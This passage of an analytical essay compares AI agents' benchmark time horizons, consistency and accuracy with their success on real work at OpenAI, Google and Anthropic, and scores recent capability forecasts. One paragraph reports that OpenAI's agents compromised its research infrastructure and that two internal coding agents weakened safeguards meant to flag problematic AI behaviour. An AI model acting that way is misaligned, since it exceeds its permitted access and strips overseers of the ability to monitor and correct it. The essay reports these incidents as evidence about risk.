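The raw ranges somewhat exaggerate the contrast between accuracy and reliability, because a score that starts at 0.69 has little room to rise. Comparing how far each falls short of a perfect score is fairer. The least accurate model fails 83% of the time and the most accurate 20%, a factor of about four. The lowest reliability score is 0.31 short of perfect and the highest 0.13, a factor of 2.4. Reliability still lags by this measure, but by a smaller margin.

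### Why the two records seem to disagree

METR's chart shows horizons growing tenfold a year, while the Princeton scores are rising slowly. The two measure different things. By definition, an agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, whether that horizon is four minutes or forty hours. As its horizon grows, an agent becomes more reliable on the tasks it could already attempt, but is just as unreliable on a new set of longer ones.

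The Princeton measures deliberately exclude accuracy, so an agent that fails a task on all five runs scores as perfectly consistent. On a benchmark of two-hour tasks, an agent with a two-minute horizon would be very consistent because it would fail almost every task. GPT-5 would be less consistent because its horizon is close to the length of those tasks. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would pass nearly all of them and be consistent again. Consistency can therefore fall before it rises as agents improve, and a group of models whose accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% covers the stretch where consistency is lowest.

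There may also be a real difference between the two kinds of work. METR's tasks are mostly software, which programs can check and developers can easily train models on, while customer service depends more on understanding what someone wants. We can't separate this effect from the difference in method using the two studies' numbers alone.

### Does high accuracy make the other measures unnecessary?

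Once agents are accurate enough, measuring their consistency separately will stop mattering, as some argue of reliability measures in general. If an agent succeeds at a given task with probability p, the probability that one of two independent runs succeeds and the other fails is 2p(1 − p). Averaged over tasks, this can't exceed 2a(1 − a), where a is the agent's overall accuracy. The share of pairs of runs that disagree is therefore at most 32% at 80% accuracy, 2% at 99%, and 0.2% at 99.9%.

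The argument doesn't extend to robustness. An agent that is 99.9% accurate in a test may do far worse on tasks or under conditions the test didn't cover, such as when a supplier changes its invoice format.

An agent's accuracy doesn't measure how much harm its failures do or whether it can warn of them. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of customs declarations right with nobody checking, and a clerk charges $50 to do one. If each mistake costs $500, mistakes add an average of 50 cents per declaration. If each costs $100,000, they add $100, twice the clerk's fee. Now suppose the agent can pick out the 1% of declarations it is least sure of, and that these include nine-tenths of its mistakes. Giving them to the clerk adds an average of 50 cents per declaration and, when each mistake costs $100,000, cuts the expected damage from $100 to about $10. This makes the agent cheaper than the clerk, although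 its own accuracy hasn't changed.

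## How well do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and usually a program that marks the result, but an employer's tasks often have neither. The few companies that measure agents on their own work report much lower success rates than the benchmarks suggest, though those rates have risen fast. For software and research tasks, agents' performance on real work seems to trail the benchmark trend by roughly one to two years. For work that only an experienced person can judge, nobody has enough data to estimate the delay.

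### OpenAI's record of its own tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in two parts in September and November, tracks how coding agents perform on work given to them by the company's researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November figures. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

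These estimates come from OpenAI, which sells the agents. In September, it said that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and that its charts left out tasks with an unclear outcome. The November figures use an updated method. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. As agents improve, researchers may hand over harder tasks, which would hide some of the progress, or learn to avoid tasks that agents usually fail, which would exaggerate it.

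Agents do much better with some help. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that share held in October, when agents completed 35% of such tasks alone, agents and people together completed at least 70%. This figure is rough because it combines results from different months and methods. An intervention also doesn't prove that the agent would have failed, since the researcher may have wanted something different.

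A success rate doesn't measure how much damage the failures do. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the models it intended to release. In October it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A company deciding whether to let agents work unsupervised would give such events far more weight than an ordinary failed task.

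### Naam's comparison

Naam compared the internal results from OpenAI, and similar ones from Google, with time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. For matched models at 80% success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Against the best model of 1 September, which had an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, the ratios were 133 and 177. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam concludes that the benchmark charts badly mislead people about what AI can do now, and that the gap is growing.

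OpenAI's two bands of task length provide a rough check. The next table shows a new calculation that treats each band as a single length near its middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fits the two curves used earlier for METR's results.

| Horizon on OpenAI's own tasks | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success, METR's curve | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 50% success, Weibull curve | 35 minutes | 2.2 hours | 3.8 times |
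| 80% success, METR's curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 80% success, Weibull curve | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 times |

Naam's 12-minute estimate falls between the two October estimates at 80% success, so his reading of OpenAI's data looks sound. The evidence for a growing gap is weaker. At 50% success, OpenAI's internal horizon doubled every 3.7 to 5 months, close to METR's 3.6. At 80%, it grew between 1.3-fold and 3-fold in seven months, while METR's trend would give almost 4-fold. But an 80% horizon of 10 to 16 minutes is far shorter than the tasks in either band, so the 80% estimates depend heavily on the curve used to extrapolate. Success rates on 15-minute tasks would show which curve is right.

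The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain, because Naam converted the 26.7 hours from ECI, Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, instead of measuring them. METR put the 50% horizon of the best models at about a work week in November, and the 50% horizons of the models in the previous section were 4 to 11 times their 80% horizons. If that still holds, the best models have an 80% horizon of about 4 to 10 hours, which is 18 to 51 times OpenAI's internal figure. The ratio of 33 falls within that range, so it is more believable than 133.

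### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap comes from differences in how METR and OpenAI estimate human time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR timed people who had the relevant skills but didn't know the project. An OpenAI researcher may have written the code the agent has to change. If a repair takes that researcher two hours and a skilled outsider six, it is a two-hour task in OpenAI's data and would be a six-hour task in METR's. If insiders typically need half as long as METR's contractors, the gap falls from 33 to about 16.

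Some real tasks may also be impossible, an objection that Naam lists. A researcher may ask an agent to fix an experiment that can't work, or describe a task so badly that nobody could do it. If 15% of the tasks in OpenAI's data were impossible, agents would have completed 54% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks, compared with 46% of all of them. METR's curve would then give an 80% horizon of about 33 minutes instead of 16, which would halve the gap again, to a factor of about 8.

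Nobody has published the true size of either correction, and other biases work in the opposite direction. Tasks with unclear outcomes may include many failures, and researchers probably do some of the hardest work themselves.

Missing context widens the gap between benchmark results and real work. METR's tasks have to contain what the agent needs, whereas some of what an OpenAI agent needs may exist only in a researcher's memory. Correcting for this would be a mistake, because an agent in any other company has the same problem. A company can write more down, but the agent's price doesn't include the time that takes.

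A ratio of horizons is easier to interpret as a delay. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap means that real work is about 18 months behind the benchmark, an 8-fold gap means 11 months, and a 133-fold gap means just over two years. The delay stays constant only if real-work horizons grow as fast as benchmark horizons. If real-work horizons double every five months instead, a 33-fold gap grows to about 63-fold within a year.

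Naam also considers whether Anthropic is simply far ahead of OpenAI and Google. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives that idea some support. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research.

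That is strong evidence that agents do useful work at Anthropic, but outsiders can't examine much of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The doubled pace is also partly a rise in ECI, so it shows models improving faster on benchmarks, and any effect on real work has to be inferred from that. By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's own research, with some components becoming automated and people still involved.

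### When people judge the whole result

An automatic grader checks only what its author thought to test. METR asked maintainers of software projects to review AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug fixes. *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026) reports that the maintainers rejected about half of the changes, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions.

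If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes at every task length, an agent whose changes pass the tests 80% of the time would produce acceptable work only 40% of the time, and no task would be short enough to give an agent better than an even chance of acceptance. In practice, the problem is less severe, because maintainers also reject some changes by people, and the author of a rejected change usually gets comments and another try. But reading the change and writing the comments is supervision, which takes the maintainer's time.

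A blogger reviewing *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* argues that the most important question about a month-long task is whether it has a test oracle, a reliable way to tell if the result is correct. The blogger is sure that models will succeed half the time on month-long tasks with an oracle within five years. On METR's current trend, that would take about seven more months. Without an oracle, correctness is ambiguous and the trend may not apply.

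METR has begun to test work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from Kinniment and colleagues. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR rates the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But one can't measure a doubling time from such ratings. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

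The lag probably arises because reinforcement learning needs a quick way to tell good results from bad ones. It has helped most in code and mathematics, which programs can mark. Tasks that are quick to check are also easy to put in a benchmark, so benchmarks contain a disproportionate share of the work that developers can train on. Employers can also check an agent's work on these tasks cheaply. An agent that writes a company's strategy will probably fail more often, and only an experienced person can tell when it has.

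### More code, fewer extra products

Another way to measure real work is to look at what organisations produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Writing code is only part of making a release. If coding took a share s of the work, and AI made coding 2.8 times as fast but left the rest unchanged, then releases would multiply by

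1/(1 − s + s/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when s is about 0.36. In this simple model, even free and instant coding would raise releases by only about 56% unless the other 64% of the work, such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval, also got faster. The estimate is rough because 180% is the upper end of the researchers' range. Some of the extra activity may also be unneeded code, and each release may contain more than before.

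OpenAI describes the same constraint in its own research, where it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, along with computing power. High-level planning makes up only a tiny fraction of what its agents write.

Proposed code changes more than tripled at the software company that He and colleagues studied. But proposed changes track coding activity more closely than releases, and a company that sets a target for them can expect more of them whether or not customers benefit.

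Some work has moved to agents. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher surveyed would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep its coding agents. This implies that these researchers think six people with agents are worth at least ten without them, a gain of at least two-thirds in each person's output. An agent that completes fewer than half of its long tasks unaided can be worth that much because a researcher can check its work and discard the failures.

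### Scoring the recent forecasts

Within two years, forecasts of agents' abilities have been both too high and too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the best 50% horizon at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the leading model's horizon was then about five hours and that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by December. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. In March, Cotra abandoned her January forecast and guessed that the best horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

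| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-progress case for 2025: a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August | GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes | Too high |
| *AI 2027* scenario: 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | 75% | Too high |
| OpenAI, autumn 2025: an automated "research intern" by September 2026 | OpenAI declared it achieved | Met, under human direction |
| Cotra, January 2026: 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | Too low |
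| Cotra, March 2026: over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | About 50 hours if the trend holds | Probably too high |

Both of Cotra's forecasts would be off by a factor of about two, or less than four months of progress on METR's trend. That is very accurate compared with the forecasts of self-driving cars. Her first forecast was too low because progress sped up, and she had set it only slightly above the old trend to allow for a speedup.

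The fast-progress case comes from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* by ryan_greenblatt (2025), who had found the arguments for it reasonably compelling. By August 2025, horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, but there had been no jump of the kind the case required. Opus 4.6 reached the 8-hour mark in February 2026, about half a year late.

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, looks more or less accurate depending on the measure. In tdo's forum thread, commenters noted after GPT-5's release that SWE-bench scores were already behind the scenario. One added that its fastest curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached little more than an hour the following February. Naam finds the scenario's horizons more than 100 times too long for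 real work at OpenAI and Google, while Mowshowitz puts the acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Both can be right, because research can speed up without agents that work alone on long tasks.

OpenAI's "research intern" illustrates the same difference. The company defines it as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says it reached this goal in September. A month later, its agents were completing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. The forecast came true for supervised use but would have failed had it required unsupervised work.

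Cotra raises the possibility that long horizons matter less than they seem to. People divide most year-long projects into smaller pieces, so agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size. If nobody repaired their failures, though, the agents would need to be very reliable. A project of 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, contains 25 such pieces. An agent that completed each piece correctly 80% of the time would get all 25 right 0.4% of the time. To have an even chance of getting them all right, it would need a success rate of about 97% on each piece. Cotra doubts that division alone will be enough, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

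### How much work is unsupervised?

Forecasts of workplace use are harder to score, because most of their target dates haven't passed and surveys often combine actual use with planned use. Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects runs to the end of 2027, and its forecast of autonomous decisions runs to 2028. Companies' plans can also change quickly, as the drop between VentureBeat's July and August surveys suggests.

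Records of what people did are better evidence, and most of them are about software. Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without asking permission in more than 40% of sessions, though they could still watch and interrupt it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about a third of code changes received no human review. The developer who proposed a change may have read it first, so at most about a third went unchecked by any person. Software is also a field where tests are easy to run and mistakes are usually easy to undo.
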